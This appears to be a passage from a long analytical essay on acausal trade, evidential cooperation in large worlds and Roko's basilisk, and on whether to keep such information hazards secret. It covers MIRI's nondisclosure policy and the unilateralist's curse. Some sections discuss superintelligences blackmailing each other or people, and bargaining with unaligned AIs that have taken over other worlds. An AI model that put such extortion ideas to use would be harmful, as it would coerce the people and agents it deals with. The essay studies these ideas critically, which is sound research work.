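ECL depends on rejecting CDT, or at least on doubting it, and many academic philosophers accept CDT. ECL's defenders reply that CDT has problems of its own. In a case devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, you have to choose between two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is the claim that the past has already determined that you will take Bet 2. You can't change the past, and Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, so Ahmed argues that CDT must recommend Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, P is false and you lose $1, whereas if you take Bet 2, P is true and you win $1.

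P is about the past, so one critic was wrong to claim that a follower of CDT could avoid the difficulty by taking Bet 2 and thereby causing P to be true. The critic argued more plausibly that strange advice in a contrived case is weak evidence against a theory. Some philosophers also question whether a person in Ahmed's case is making a genuine decision.

Someone who thinks CDT is probably right might still act on ECL as a bet. William MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that much more is at stake if evidential decision theory (EDT) is right, because one's choice then bears on so many other agents, and that even a small credence in EDT is therefore enough reason to act as it recommends. With a 5% credence in EDT, the 40,000 units in the earlier example have an expected value of 2,000, compared with less than 1 unit lost if CDT is right. This looks a lot like Pascal's mugging. ECL's defenders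 agree that it would be for someone nearly certain of CDT, but they think nobody should be that certain.

They also deny that having only a tiny influence on any single agent makes ECL a long shot. If each of a million balls has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, there will almost certainly be about a thousand blue balls. But if all the balls must be the same colour, with a one in a thousand chance that the colour is blue, there will almost certainly be none. Doubt about decision theory is like the second case, because if CDT is right, none of one's choices influence anyone acausally. How much of a gamble ECL is therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks CDT is to be right.

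Even people who accept the theory have to work out what counts as cooperating, which is much harder in real decisions than in toy examples. Distant agents have different options from ours and may have a different idea of what it means to do nothing. ECL's defenders suggest a general commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone one is cooperating with, since agents in very different situations could all think of that. They also mention an unpublished argument that the differences are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. Their best guess is that the differences aren't that severe, but outsiders can't assess the argument without seeing it.

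It is also hard to say who the other cooperators are. A superintelligence that already knew what humans had done could no longer influence it, and so might have no reason of this kind to help us. Influence might also run in a circle, from Alice to Bob to Charlie and back to Alice. ECL's defenders think Alice should help Charlie. This makes sense if she is following the rule "help whoever influences you", because Bob is then more likely to follow it too and help her. For now, ECL's defenders recommend leaving such details to the future and doing things that a broad range of agents would like, which is fairly close to Yudkowsky's advice.

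Acausal effects could also be bad, and large enough to outweigh everything else. One reader imagined an action worth between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹ if acausal influence is real and 10²⁰ if it isn't, with a 10% chance that it is real. The action's expected value is then between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, and the 10²⁰, the only part anyone understands, is too small to matter. ECL's defenders reply that everyone faces this problem, because ignoring acausal effects doesn't make them go away. That is fair, but someone who is unsure whether her effects are good or bad still has no extra reason to follow ECL.

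### Threats and trades between AI systems

Dai very probably wrote the comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that expressed fear about what might happen between AIs once they exist, because the passage describing the writer's aims appears word for word in Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste*.

Most of the reasons for thinking humans are safe from blackmail depend on human limitations. A person can't model a superintelligence well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff, but another superintelligence might. It might also control enough resources to be worth threatening. The commenter worried about such threats whether or not the AI was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended. An AI that cares about people could even be easier to threaten in one respect, since a blackmailer could threaten to hurt them.

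The commenter doubted that anyone would fully understand the problem soon without a superintelligence's help. Dai's essay accordingly asks for something broader than research on acausal threats. He wants AI systems whose philosophical ability keeps up with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical mistakes instead of going along with them. Like Yudkowsky, he expects AI to do much of the work, but he doesn't assume that an AI with good values will also be good at philosophy. One reviewer of the essay thought that only "a literal galaxy brain" should negotiate with other universes, but had come to agree that becoming philosophically competent might be one of humanity's most important goals.

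In 2026, the LessWrong user who told the story about apples gave another reason to expect such trade between AIs. Traders need a good model of each other's decisions, and an AI already has one if its partner is a copy of itself. If most future minds are digital, such trade could become common. The user added that people may have only a short time to influence how AI systems reason about cooperation and commitment.

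Two copies with the same goals can coordinate without talking, but they have little to trade because each already wants what the other wants. Trade requires partners who reason alike but want different things, or are at least in different situations. An AI can also learn little from its own copies about minds that somebody else built.

The argument about timing is stronger, and ECL's advocates make a version of it too. If people build a misaligned AI, or if those who control an aligned one don't want it to consider ECL, there may be no later chance to change the AI's approach. This matters only if AI systems wouldn't all reach the same conclusions about decision theory anyway. The advocates acknowledge that working on ECL could take effort away from alignment.

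*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* discusses a more concrete use. People in worlds where alignment succeeds might bargain with AIs that take over in other worlds to get them to spare the humans there. Leaving the humans one planet would take up only a small part of the resources such an AI could use, and an AI that might be in a simulation has a reason to do so if the simulators might otherwise shut it down. But the people who run the simulations or give the AI something in return would be those who had already solved alignment. Present-day humans can't rescue anyone in another world, so most of this work can wait as well.

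### How much priority should it have?

A few researchers have roughly estimated how much ECL matters. Lukas Finnveden estimated in 2023 that it makes the case for working on AI systems that benefit other value systems 1.5 to 10 times stronger. He didn't estimate how strong that case was to begin with, so it could still be weak. Oesterheld thought that acting on ECL would benefit his values about as much as if the agents like him who share those values had 1.5 to 5 times the resources.

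Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that building an AI that does what ECL recommends might be 20% as good as building an aligned one, and 20% as tractable, which multiply to 4%. Allowing for other ways ECL could be useful, he put the value of working out its recommendations and implementing them at 5–10% of the value of alignment. He later said that both 20% figures seemed too low. The 5–10% estimate compares being handed all the answers to one problem with being handed all the answers to the other, so it doesn't measure how much a researcher would achieve by spending a year on either.

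Others give the subject less weight. The writer who told the apple story compared it to cosmology, which is fascinating but less urgent than AI safety. Dai himself has apparently said that he is very confused about how to apply theories like UDT in practice and relies mostly on other views, including ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Davidson's sceptic warned against deferring much to people who have thought about acausal trade for a long time, since people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas. The same caution applies to the estimates for ECL, which come largely from people who have worked on it, because those who think a subject is pointless rarely try to calculate its value.

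### Specialists or a wider public?

Few of these arguments imply that many people should study acausal trade. The writer who told the apple story thought a few people working carefully on the foundations might be enough. If threats between AI systems are a real danger, decision theorists and the people who design those systems most need to understand them. Most people don't need to learn decision theory to put ECL into practice either. Christiano compares its practical side to the common-sense idea that people should be generous to anyone who would have been generous to them if their positions were reversed.

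The best case for wider discussion comes from what Dai has written about hard philosophical problems in AI safety generally. He would like philosophers to start by making these problems "more legible" to AI researchers, key decision makers and the public, not necessarily by trying to solve them. For acausal threats, this might mean that someone in charge of an AI project knows the problem exists and is unsolved, which she could learn in an afternoon.

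Another reason for specialists to have an audience is that nobody can test their theories by experiment. Criticism is therefore one of the few ways to catch a mistake, and some of the best objections to ECL and acausal trade came from readers in comment sections. Such criticism requires a modest number of people who know the theory and don't already believe in it. Everyone else can treat the subject like cosmology and read about it if they find it interesting.

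## Is it safer to leave the subject to a few researchers?

Most people can leave acausal trade to specialists, as they do with cosmology, but cosmologists don't hide their results. Anyone who wants to restrict the subject has to show that spreading knowledge of it would do harm. Yudkowsky tried to show this on Reddit in 2014, when he explained why he had deleted Roko's post. His argument doesn't assume that the basilisk works.

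### Yudkowsky's precautionary argument

His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Roko's post is close to a large class of similar ideas.
2. Each of them may look false, but some unknown variant might survive the objections and harm the people who know it.
3. Knowing such an idea can't benefit anyone.
4. So publishing one can only do harm or do nothing, and people shouldn't publish any of them.

He compared publishing these ideas to spray-painting a dangerous image on walls, as the villains do in Langford's "BLIT". The image is of no use to passers-by, so people can paint over it without first working out how likely it is to hurt them.

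The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise. Let p be the probability that an idea is harmful, H the harm it would do, and B the benefit of publishing it. Publishing is worthwhile if B is greater than p × H. If B is zero, this is never true, however small p is, which is why Yudkowsky could call the probability irrelevant. If B is even slightly above zero, the probability matters. For example, if the harm would be a thousand times as large as the benefit, publishing is right whenever p is below 0.1%. The decision then requires weighing the expected harm against the benefit, and nobody has good figures for either.

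For a typical reader in July 2010, who could do little with Roko's idea except worry about it, B was probably close to zero. But Roko had offered the idea as a reason not to build an AI based on CEV, and if he was right, the people who hoped to build one needed to know. Yudkowsky saw no benefit there because he thought Roko was obviously wrong about CEV. That is a judgement about whether the idea is true, but the precautionary argument was supposed to work without one. A variant that worked would be very useful to somebody designing an AI that has to resist blackmail. The second and third premises are therefore in tension, because the variants most likely to be dangerous are also the ones that designers would most want to know about. This favours telling only the designers rather than keeping the idea from everyone.

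Once an idea has spread, people who are already frightened can also gain a lot from hearing why the threat fails. Yudkowsky's rule that experts should never explain this would leave them alone with their fear. He broke the rule in the comment that announced it, where he set out his main objection to the basilisk "with some reluctance". He added that he knew of other obstacles but wouldn't describe them in case his reasoning had a flaw, so readers had to trust that those obstacles existed and were sound.

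It is also unclear where the class ends. Few works are closer to Roko's argument than Yudkowsky's own writing on TDT, since Roko was trying to derive a threat from it. Yudkowsky could reply that TDT has benefits, which is true, but then someone has to weigh benefits against dangers for each idea. His institute, MIRI, seems to have done this. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) quotes Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, who recalled that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure one of its mathematical results wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with TDT, which evidently passed.

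### Shulman's estimate

In December 2010, Shulman judged that learning the idea had negative expected value for most people. This position is more cautious than Yudkowsky's argument and easier to defend. Shulman based his estimate on a small probability of a large harm, and he didn't say that the idea was useless. He also said that Yudkowsky's views on the issue predated Roko's post and were more general than a worry about botched attempts at Friendly AI. This supports Yudkowsky's later claim that he had been thinking about a whole class of ideas.

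Shulman warned that new information could easily change the estimate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reading about the idea is worth 1 unit to a curious reader and the possible harm is 1,000,000 units. If the chance of harm is three in a million, the reader loses 2 units on average. If it is one in two million, the reader gains half a unit on average. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart by thinking about superintelligences, so a single good argument could change whether the reader gains or loses on average. Most of the arguments since 2010, such as the one that an AI would do as well by bluffing, have made the harm look less likely. The old estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether the harm outweighs the benefit today.

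It is also consistent with a minority of readers gaining, presumably including people who work on the problem. If 10,000 readers each lose 1 unit and one of them finds a way to build agents that can't be blackmailed, publishing might still be worth it. It would be better to reach only that reader, which is why restricting the subject to specialists is attractive, but it is hard to know in advance who that reader is.

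Shulman added that he had spent about half an hour trying to think of another topic with the same features and had found none. If there are no others, a restriction on these grounds could cover only one kind of argument about blackmail and leave the rest of decision theory open to discussion.

### The unilateralist's curse

A researcher who has decided that an idea is safe to publish still has a reason to hesitate if other people know the idea and have kept quiet. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases where any member of a group can do something that affects everybody, and all of them want what is best. Whoever is most optimistic about the action decides whether it happens. The larger the group, the more likely that its most optimistic member has made a mistake.

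Suppose ten people know of a harmful idea, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten relied on the same argument, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would be closer to 5%.

In a similar example from Bostrom and colleagues, people's estimates of an action's value scatter around the truth. If the action is bad by as much as the typical error (one standard deviation), a single person will wrongly favour it about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one will favour it is about half.

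Roko's post looks like a case of this. Shulman and Yudkowsky had both thought about dangers of this kind before July 2010, and neither seems to have written publicly about them. Roko, who had talked to Shulman about his work, did write about them publicly, and one person was enough to make them public. This means that he should have asked the others first, as he later said himself. It doesn't prove that he was wrong, since the odd one out is sometimes the only person who is right.

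The simplest remedy is for people to discount their own optimism. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a person's estimate of an action's value should be before they act. When two people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. When four could act, the threshold is one standard deviation. Another remedy is to let the group decide, with members still free to think it is wrong. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would remove the bias towards acting.

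The choice of rule makes a large difference. In the table, which continues the example of ten people, each person also has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless and useful idea to be dangerous.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful idea gets out | Chance that a useful idea stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them may publish | 40% | almost none |
| Any one of them may veto | almost none | 40% |
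| One of them decides for all | 5% | 5% |
| A majority decides | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can veto an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. A LessWrong user once proposed something close to a veto for research on Friendly AI, saying that its supporters should halt all research until they reached agreement with Wei Dai or others who had reservations. With enough doubters, such a rule would stop nearly all research, including work that would have made people safer.

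Voting looks almost perfect in the table, but only because the ten people make independent mistakes. It also requires all ten to know the idea. This is no problem if they already do, but a group that wanted a wider range of opinions would have to tell more people. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that disclosing information may itself be the action in dispute.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst of blackmail, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues who had access presumably thought he shouldn't, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this admission and argues that the world has gained from people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better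 than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse only offset this. Scientists today win prizes for being first and original, so they may need more restraint than their predecessors did.

Whether people who write about acausal threats need more restraint depends on where they write. In 2010, LessWrong encouraged them to publish by awarding points for clever new arguments, but Yudkowsky discouraged them by deleting such arguments. The unilateralist's curse is a better reason for caution there now that his ban has ended.

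### How long could a few people keep a secret?

Restraint is useful only if it keeps the idea from spreading. Suppose 20 people share a secret, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any given year. The chance that someone leaks it is about 55% within two years and about 87% (1 − 0.98^100) within five.

This calculation also assumes independence, but some groups may be more careful than others. If half of all such groups never leaked and the members of the other half each had a 4% chance of leaking a year, the average would still be 2%, but only about 49% of the secrets would escape within five years. With groups of five people and the original 2% chance, about 40% would escape in that time. A very small and careful group might therefore keep a secret for a long time, but it would have few people to notice its mistakes.

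An idea can also get out without a leak if somebody else thinks of it. Bostrom and colleagues describe how Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. In the late 1970s, the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works, which only four governments were thought to know. Reinventing acausal blackmail takes much less effort. It requires some knowledge of TDT or a similar theory and the idea that a superintelligence might exist one day, and people can read about both for free.

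Keeping an upsetting idea private for a while can still be valuable, because it spares the people who would have read it in that time and gives researchers a chance to find a proof that agents can safely refuse. But a plan that depends on the public never finding out is a poor one.

### The plan for a closed team

Researchers at SIAI had another reason for secrecy besides protecting readers. Work on Friendly AI, including decision theory, might help someone build an unfriendly AI. In a LessWrong discussion in the early 2010s, one participant said that Yudkowsky was pretty set on a "basement-style" project, in which a small team would work in private.

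Dai saw problems with doing even the safe-looking parts in public. It is hard to tell beforehand whether a problem is safe, and hard to stop once the research has momentum. He had come to worry that decision theory itself was dangerous, and even he was having trouble stopping. The research problems are also connected. To work out what CEV should mean, a researcher needs to know what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't proved. Even if the first researchers are very careful, their papers will attract others who are less careful or who want an academic reputation.

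The other participant replied that he and Yudkowsky both agreed. Dai found this confusing, because SIAI was supporting research associates who could publish openly and had put out a list of open problems. He asked why, if people there already knew about the slippery slope, nobody had mentioned it when they were discussing whether to publish papers on UDT.

Vladimir Nesov defended doing the research openly at first and privately later. He thought a closed project would probably never get started by itself, while an open one could develop enough theory to attract brilliant young mathematicians and to show when the private work should begin. He saw no hurry to end the open work because the theory was still so undeveloped. As he remembered his estimates, the chance that someone would eventually solve Friendly AI was about 5% if people worked on it before anyone could run a copy of a human brain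 on a computer, and about 3% if they waited.

Dai answered that open research would also make it more likely that an unfriendly AI arrived before people could try other routes, such as copying brains or making humans more intelligent. He added that a community of open researchers would be hard to stop, so SIAI would have to stop encouraging it well before the private project began. This second point is convincing, and Dai's own difficulty in stopping is good evidence for it. It is much harder to judge which approach is safer overall, because Nesov's case depends on a difference of two percentage points between numbers he was recalling from memory, and a small change in either would reverse it.

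By 2013 SIAI had become MIRI, and someone defending its habit of not sharing everything said that, as far as they knew, no existing knowledge was imminently dangerous. The aim was to build a long-term advantage over projects that were trying to build powerful AI without making it friendly, which would be impossible if the friendly side shared every line of research until it became dangerous. One user doubted that the plan could work, because a group can hide a small, self-contained trade secret but not a large body of knowledge that people have to keep developing. Another LessWrong user wrote that secret knowledge "increasingly isn't possible, and increasingly isn't knowledge", since it is almost impossible to do science alone.

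These replies are strong against a plan to build an entire science in private, but weaker against hiding one argument about blackmail, which is much more like a trade secret. Hiding one argument wouldn't give the friendly side much of a lead, though. In the same 2013 discussion, someone speaking for MIRI said that danger was almost never the reason for its silence, and that writing things up was just hard.

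### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

MIRI turned its habit into a formal policy in 2018. Soares, its executive director, called the approach "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

Soares explained the danger with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that a computer's rounding errors can't exceed what the user assumed. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to share with everyone. Probability theory doesn't recognise pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If a better understanding of how to align AI turned out to be like probability theory, publishing it might help people build powerful AI that wasn't aligned.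 Nobody could tell in advance which kind a given insight would be, so he favoured long delays.

He also thought secrecy helped researchers think. Those who knew they would have to publish tended to avoid ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely. Soares acknowledged substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors, and the longer it waited to release a result, the more likely someone else would waste time rediscovering it. Overall, he expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

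The policy mainly covered new research that involved writing software, not acausal threats. MIRI had already published its work on functional decision theory, which Soares said had no practical use for people working on machine learning. But the policy is the closest thing to a test of whether a small group working privately on hard conceptual problems does better than an open one. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought the step was useful if only because it would generate data on what happens when an organisation does this.

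In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) acknowledged limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about. It also reported Soares's view that the new directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus. MIRI was scaling the work back, according to its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020). In 2018, Soares had written that MIRI's focus wasn't on outreach of any kind. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives broad public communication and policy change as its new top priority, because MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time.

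Clark's data is a single case, and it doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. Most ambitious research fails, and nobody ran an open version of the same project for comparison. The case does count against the hope that a few talented people would make rapid progress if they didn't have to explain themselves. Because most of the work is still private, outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were bad or whether someone elsewhere could have fixed them.

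### Choosing and checking the few

The obvious candidates for a small group studying acausal threats in private are the people who already understand the subject, but they aren't a neutral sample. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar problem with letting only those able to take an action vote on it. People who thought the action was a bad idea may have stopped learning how to do it, leaving voters who are too favourable. Likewise, decision theorists who think acausal blackmail is nonsense will mostly have moved on to other work, so the remaining experts may overestimate its danger.

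The people at risk also have a claim to be consulted, but nobody can explain the decision to them without exposing them to the ideas that might harm them. American microbiologists could discuss the safety of recombinant DNA with anyone, because hearing about a dangerous microbe doesn't infect the listener. In 1974 they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they reached broad agreement on guidelines at Asilomar the following February.

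A private group would also be bad at catching its own mistakes. Its members would probably have learned decision theory from the same few authors and from each other, so their errors wouldn't be independent, and voting would help much less than the table suggests. The group could wrongly conclude that an argument was dangerous and hide it for decades, and nobody outside could point out the argument's flaw.

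Outsiders can still ask about secret research without asking for the secret itself. In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked MIRI to account for the projects it hadn't described. For any that were too dangerous to explain, the reader wanted to know roughly what kind of projects they were, how many hours people had spent on them, whether they were still active, and whether they had led to anything. An employee replied that people were overestimating how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The employee said MIRI had adopted its closed policy because of that fear, but had other reasons for not publishing complete lists of its outputs and spending. This fits the 2013 remark that writing things up is hard. It also shows that when a group keeps its research secret, outsiders can't tell whether a result is missing because it's dangerous or because nobody has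 written it up.

The reader's questions would work less well for acausal threats. A group could reassure people by announcing every year that it had found no working form of blackmail. But if it declined to comment one year, everyone would know there was something to find, and some would start looking. To avoid this, the group would have to say nothing from the start or be willing to lie, and either way it could do little to reassure anyone.

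### Keeping the idea from an AI

Another reason for silence is that public discussion might teach a future AI to make threats. People who work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) sometimes worry about this. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post written in reply to them, argues that the worry is misplaced because an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more intelligent than the people trying to keep the idea from it and would have read the whole internet. Threats are also an obvious idea. Drug cartels and authoritarian governments already threaten people's families, and religions have threatened eternal torment for thousands of years.

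The post also argues that exotic threats are less useful than ordinary ones. If someone told a president that a vast number of simulated beings would be tortured unless she obeyed, she would think the speaker was crazy and ignore the threat. Even a philosopher who took the threat seriously would be easier to frighten with a threat to her job or family.

This argument is persuasive about what an AI would know, and it removes one reason for silence. But it doesn't address Yudkowsky's reason, which was his worry about what the victims of blackmail would know. An AI could know everything about threats and still have no acausal way to threaten someone who had never considered the idea.

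The post's last argument, which applies to both kinds of threat, is that a small, closed group is unlikely to solve any complex problem, and that people shouldn't risk terrible outcomes on the judgement of a few researchers who may all see the world in the same way. MIRI's experience gives this some support, and so does the likelihood that members of a closed group would share the same mistakes. But having more people know about the problem helps only if they work on it, and many readers could be frightened without doing any research. A dozen new specialists could bring different views without much publicity.

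One commenter thought the post had merit but objected to the author's approach. The commenter was unsure whether more open discussion would be good or bad overall, and recommended keeping roughly the current level of caution. They said that anyone who wants to treat a possible information hazard more casually should first talk privately to the people who are most worried, find out how much opinions vary, and consider the unilateralist's curse, because it is much easier to publish later than to take something back. The author replied that they had already spoken to a bunch of people and had heard no arguments that changed their mind. That doesn't really answer the objection, because what matters for the curse is how many of those people would have published the post. An author who publishes because they personally remain unconvinced is following the rule that lets a harmful idea out 40% of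 the time.

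## What did the ban do to the community's judgement and reputation?

Someone who says an idea is too dangerous to discuss can't fully explain why without revealing the idea. Readers therefore can't check the claim and have to decide how far to trust the person making it. This was awkward on LessWrong in 2010, because that person was Yudkowsky, who had spent most of the previous four years teaching people to check arguments for themselves.

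### Should readers have taken Yudkowsky's word for it?

In the December 2010 argument, Yudkowsky asked one critic whether their theory required him and several other long-standing members to be really stupid about something the critic could simply see. If so, he suggested, the critic should notice their own confusion. The critic replied that nobody had to be an idiot, and that the two of them probably agreed, more or less, on how threatening the idea was. But the critic thought that censoring it did far more harm than Yudkowsky realised, and that his position in the group and ties to SIAI might be biasing his estimate.

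Another user thought people should trust Yudkowsky here because of the credibility he had earned elsewhere. The user said this was "the one issue on which he is asserting this authority", and that explaining his reasoning would do harm if he was right. The argument has some merit. Yudkowsky had explained himself at length on nearly everything else, so readers could judge how well he reasoned. He would deserve much less trust if he asked for it regularly.

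The best reply was that experts tend to be overconfident about matters just outside their field. The user who made it considered Yudkowsky brilliant on the theory of rationality, but thought he reacted emotionally to risks and then made beginner's mistakes. The decision to delete a post also depended on predicting how people would react, in which Yudkowsky had no special expertise. The reaction to the deletion suggests the user was right about Yudkowsky's grasp of people, but it is not evidence about his grasp of decision theory.

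Somebody else listed clever people with odd beliefs, such as the logician Kurt Gödel, who believed in ghosts and feared being poisoned by refrigerator gases. The user defending Yudkowsky objected that anyone can collect such examples. They show that a brilliant person might be wrong, which nobody had denied, but not how often brilliant people are wrong.

How strongly a ban suggests danger depends on how often the person imposing it raises false alarms. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a strange new idea is dangerous, and that Yudkowsky would ban 90% of dangerous ideas. If he would also ban 1% of harmless ones, a ban should raise the reader's estimate from 1% to about 48%. If he would ban 10% of harmless ones, it should rise only to about 8%. Readers could learn little about this rate from his essays on other subjects, and nothing from his record on bans, since he had banned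 one topic and nobody could check whether he had been right.

He later explained that such ideas should be removed whether or not they are plausible, which makes the ban even less informative. Somebody following that rule would ban harmless ideas as readily as dangerous ones, so the ban should have left the reader's estimate at 1%. The user who became distressed was therefore wrong to take the censorship as a sign that the idea had merit, but he couldn't have known this in 2010.

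One user could not decide which side was right. He found it hard to believe that somebody who wrote such good essays could be so wrong, and he worried about spreading the idea in case he was the one who had misunderstood. The most useful advice he got was that when a person you consider very rational does something that looks absurd, you should become less sure both that the person is rational and that the act is absurd, and then look at your evidence for each separately. Another user told him to think of rationality as a percentage, because somebody who is wrong only 10% of the time is impressive but still makes mistakes.

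The critic who had answered Yudkowsky also noticed that most people who objected to the ban were outside the circle around Yudkowsky and SIAI, and suggested that this might make them less biased. But the same pattern would appear if insiders understood the danger better. Shulman, who had ties to SIAI and thought the idea better left unread, still called the deletion a mistake, so someone could have an insider's knowledge of the hazard and disagree with Yudkowsky about what to do. Several old members agreed with Yudkowsky, but if some were taking his word for it, those members added no support beyond his own opinion.

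Because readers couldn't examine the argument, some scrutinized Yudkowsky instead. The dispute over one deleted post became an argument about whether he should have any influence over humanity's future. One reader said that if he believed he was working on the policy of a future superintelligence, the stakes gave him a motive to deceive people. Another found an old statement in which he said his first allegiance was to the Singularity (the arrival of superhuman intelligence), not humanity. He had since changed his mind, which reassured some people, but others thought he was as arrogant as before.

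In a related complaint, one user wanted to call an AI "Friendly" only if people had also created it in a friendly way, with the public's informed consent. He compared Yudkowsky's position to a quarrel in which your partner accepts that you meant well and that things turned out fine, but is still angry that you didn't ask. Someone replied that a public consensus could take years, and that millions of people the AI might have saved would die in the meantime. Even if that reply works for AI, it doesn't help justify the ban, because Yudkowsky could have consulted a few people about a blog post in an afternoon.

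### Did the critics leave?

Another participant thought that a leader who keeps arguing from his own authority will cause "evaporative cooling". The members with the most doubts leave first, which makes the remaining group more uniform, just as the fastest molecules escape from hot coffee and leave the rest cooler. Yudkowsky had written about this effect in 2007. One user complained that Yudkowsky had once treated it as a risk but now seemed to be speeding it up.

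Suppose 60 members of a group support a decision and 40 oppose it. If half of the opponents leave, support rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining members then hear fewer objections and may become more confident, which gives the other opponents another reason to leave.

Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened on LessWrong. Checking would require a list of who stopped posting after July 2010 and what they had thought of the ban. Roko is the obvious example, since he deleted his account, but he was back by December. In *Best career models for doing research?* he attributed his disillusionment mainly to what he had learned in five years of trying to save the world. He had concluded that most people are selfish and irrational, and that those who try to help bear the whole burden and almost certainly fail.

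There is better evidence that disagreement survived. V_V, who criticised Yudkowsky in the 2014 thread about xkcd, was still doing so under Bensinger's article a year later, and so were several others. People have also gone on questioning his authority in the neighbouring effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* concedes that he may have thought about AI risk more than anyone else. It argues that this is at least counterbalanced by a series of dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions, from which he hasn't obviously learned. (Its author later said that a second version would either defend the overall claim about deference more explicitly or drop it.)

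However, people who left quietly in 2010 wouldn't appear in any of these discussions. The later criticism shows that the site didn't become unanimous, but the share of critics could still have fallen. In 2014, Yudkowsky also expelled people from the Facebook group. Expulsions can make a group more uniform, just as voluntary departures can.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum blames Yudkowsky's influence for an insular way of speaking and for teaching people to think they know better than experts such as the philosopher David Chalmers. The critic says the charge about insular speech rests on a personal impression. Even if both charges are accurate, the ban may not be the cause, because a popular writer can have these effects on his readers without banning anything.

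### What happened to discussion on the site?

One user said the ban had removed LessWrong as a place to discuss Friendly AI and decision theory "in any depth beyond superficial advocacy". Another said the site had become the sort of place where posts disappear. Someone replied that this was a knee-jerk reaction, which rationalists should be able to notice and overcome. But it is rational to write less about a subject if a moderator may delete what you write.

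The way Yudkowsky enforced the ban made this worse. The user whose long comment vanished without notice didn't know whether other comments had been deleted too. One reader called this "kinda creepy". Another thought hiding deletions was a standard way to deal with trolls, who then assume that people are ignoring them, but considered it rude to do this to someone writing in good faith. Yudkowsky had also announced that he would treat reposting deleted comments as hostile and ask offenders to leave. One user pointed out that this might cover people who had removed the forbidden details and wanted to post the rest. Writers who couldn't tell what was banned, and wouldn't be told when their comments were deleted, had good reason to avoid even loosely related topics.

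The site may not have lost much discussion of decision theory. Nesov got around the problem in 2010 by asking people to discuss blackmail without mentioning powerful AIs, and users have written dozens of posts about acausal trade since 2011. The ban probably did the most damage to work on how an AI might threaten people, where an outsider with a good objection could also have been most useful. Shulman didn't think LessWrong was any worse for lacking that content, but the fear and uncertainty around it seemed harmful to him.

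Waitingforgodel said that the deletion left him unsure what might go next. Shulman responded with a bet of $500 against $50 that LessWrong would ban no further topic. He wanted the bet to exclude obvious cases such as spam, threats, stalking, illegal activity and the publication of bank PINs. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had asked members not to discuss AI when the site was new, and later to back off from arguments about gender, but hadn't deleted anything to enforce this.

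Another user warned that the bet would create perverse incentives, presumably because whoever accepted it could win $500 by provoking Yudkowsky into a ban. Someone (apparently waitingforgodel) later regretted not taking it, and was told that his post had only been moved to another part of the site. The offer is good evidence of what a well-informed person expected. But it covers only formal bans, and a single ban can lead people to avoid a subject for years.

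*Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, gives a much more favourable picture of the site. Ngo counts early LessWrong among the most productive intellectual environments because it strongly encouraged unusual thinking. He was making a point about a different organisation and wasn't assessing the ban. But LessWrong was little more than a year old when Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, so unless Ngo means only the time before that, the ban can't have stopped unusual thinking there.

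### What did outsiders conclude?

Outsiders naturally inferred from the ban that people on LessWrong believed the argument, and members who didn't believe it couldn't say so there. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, Bensinger largely blames the ban for the resulting myths. Journalists and wiki editors had to work from rumours and forum logs they only partly understood.

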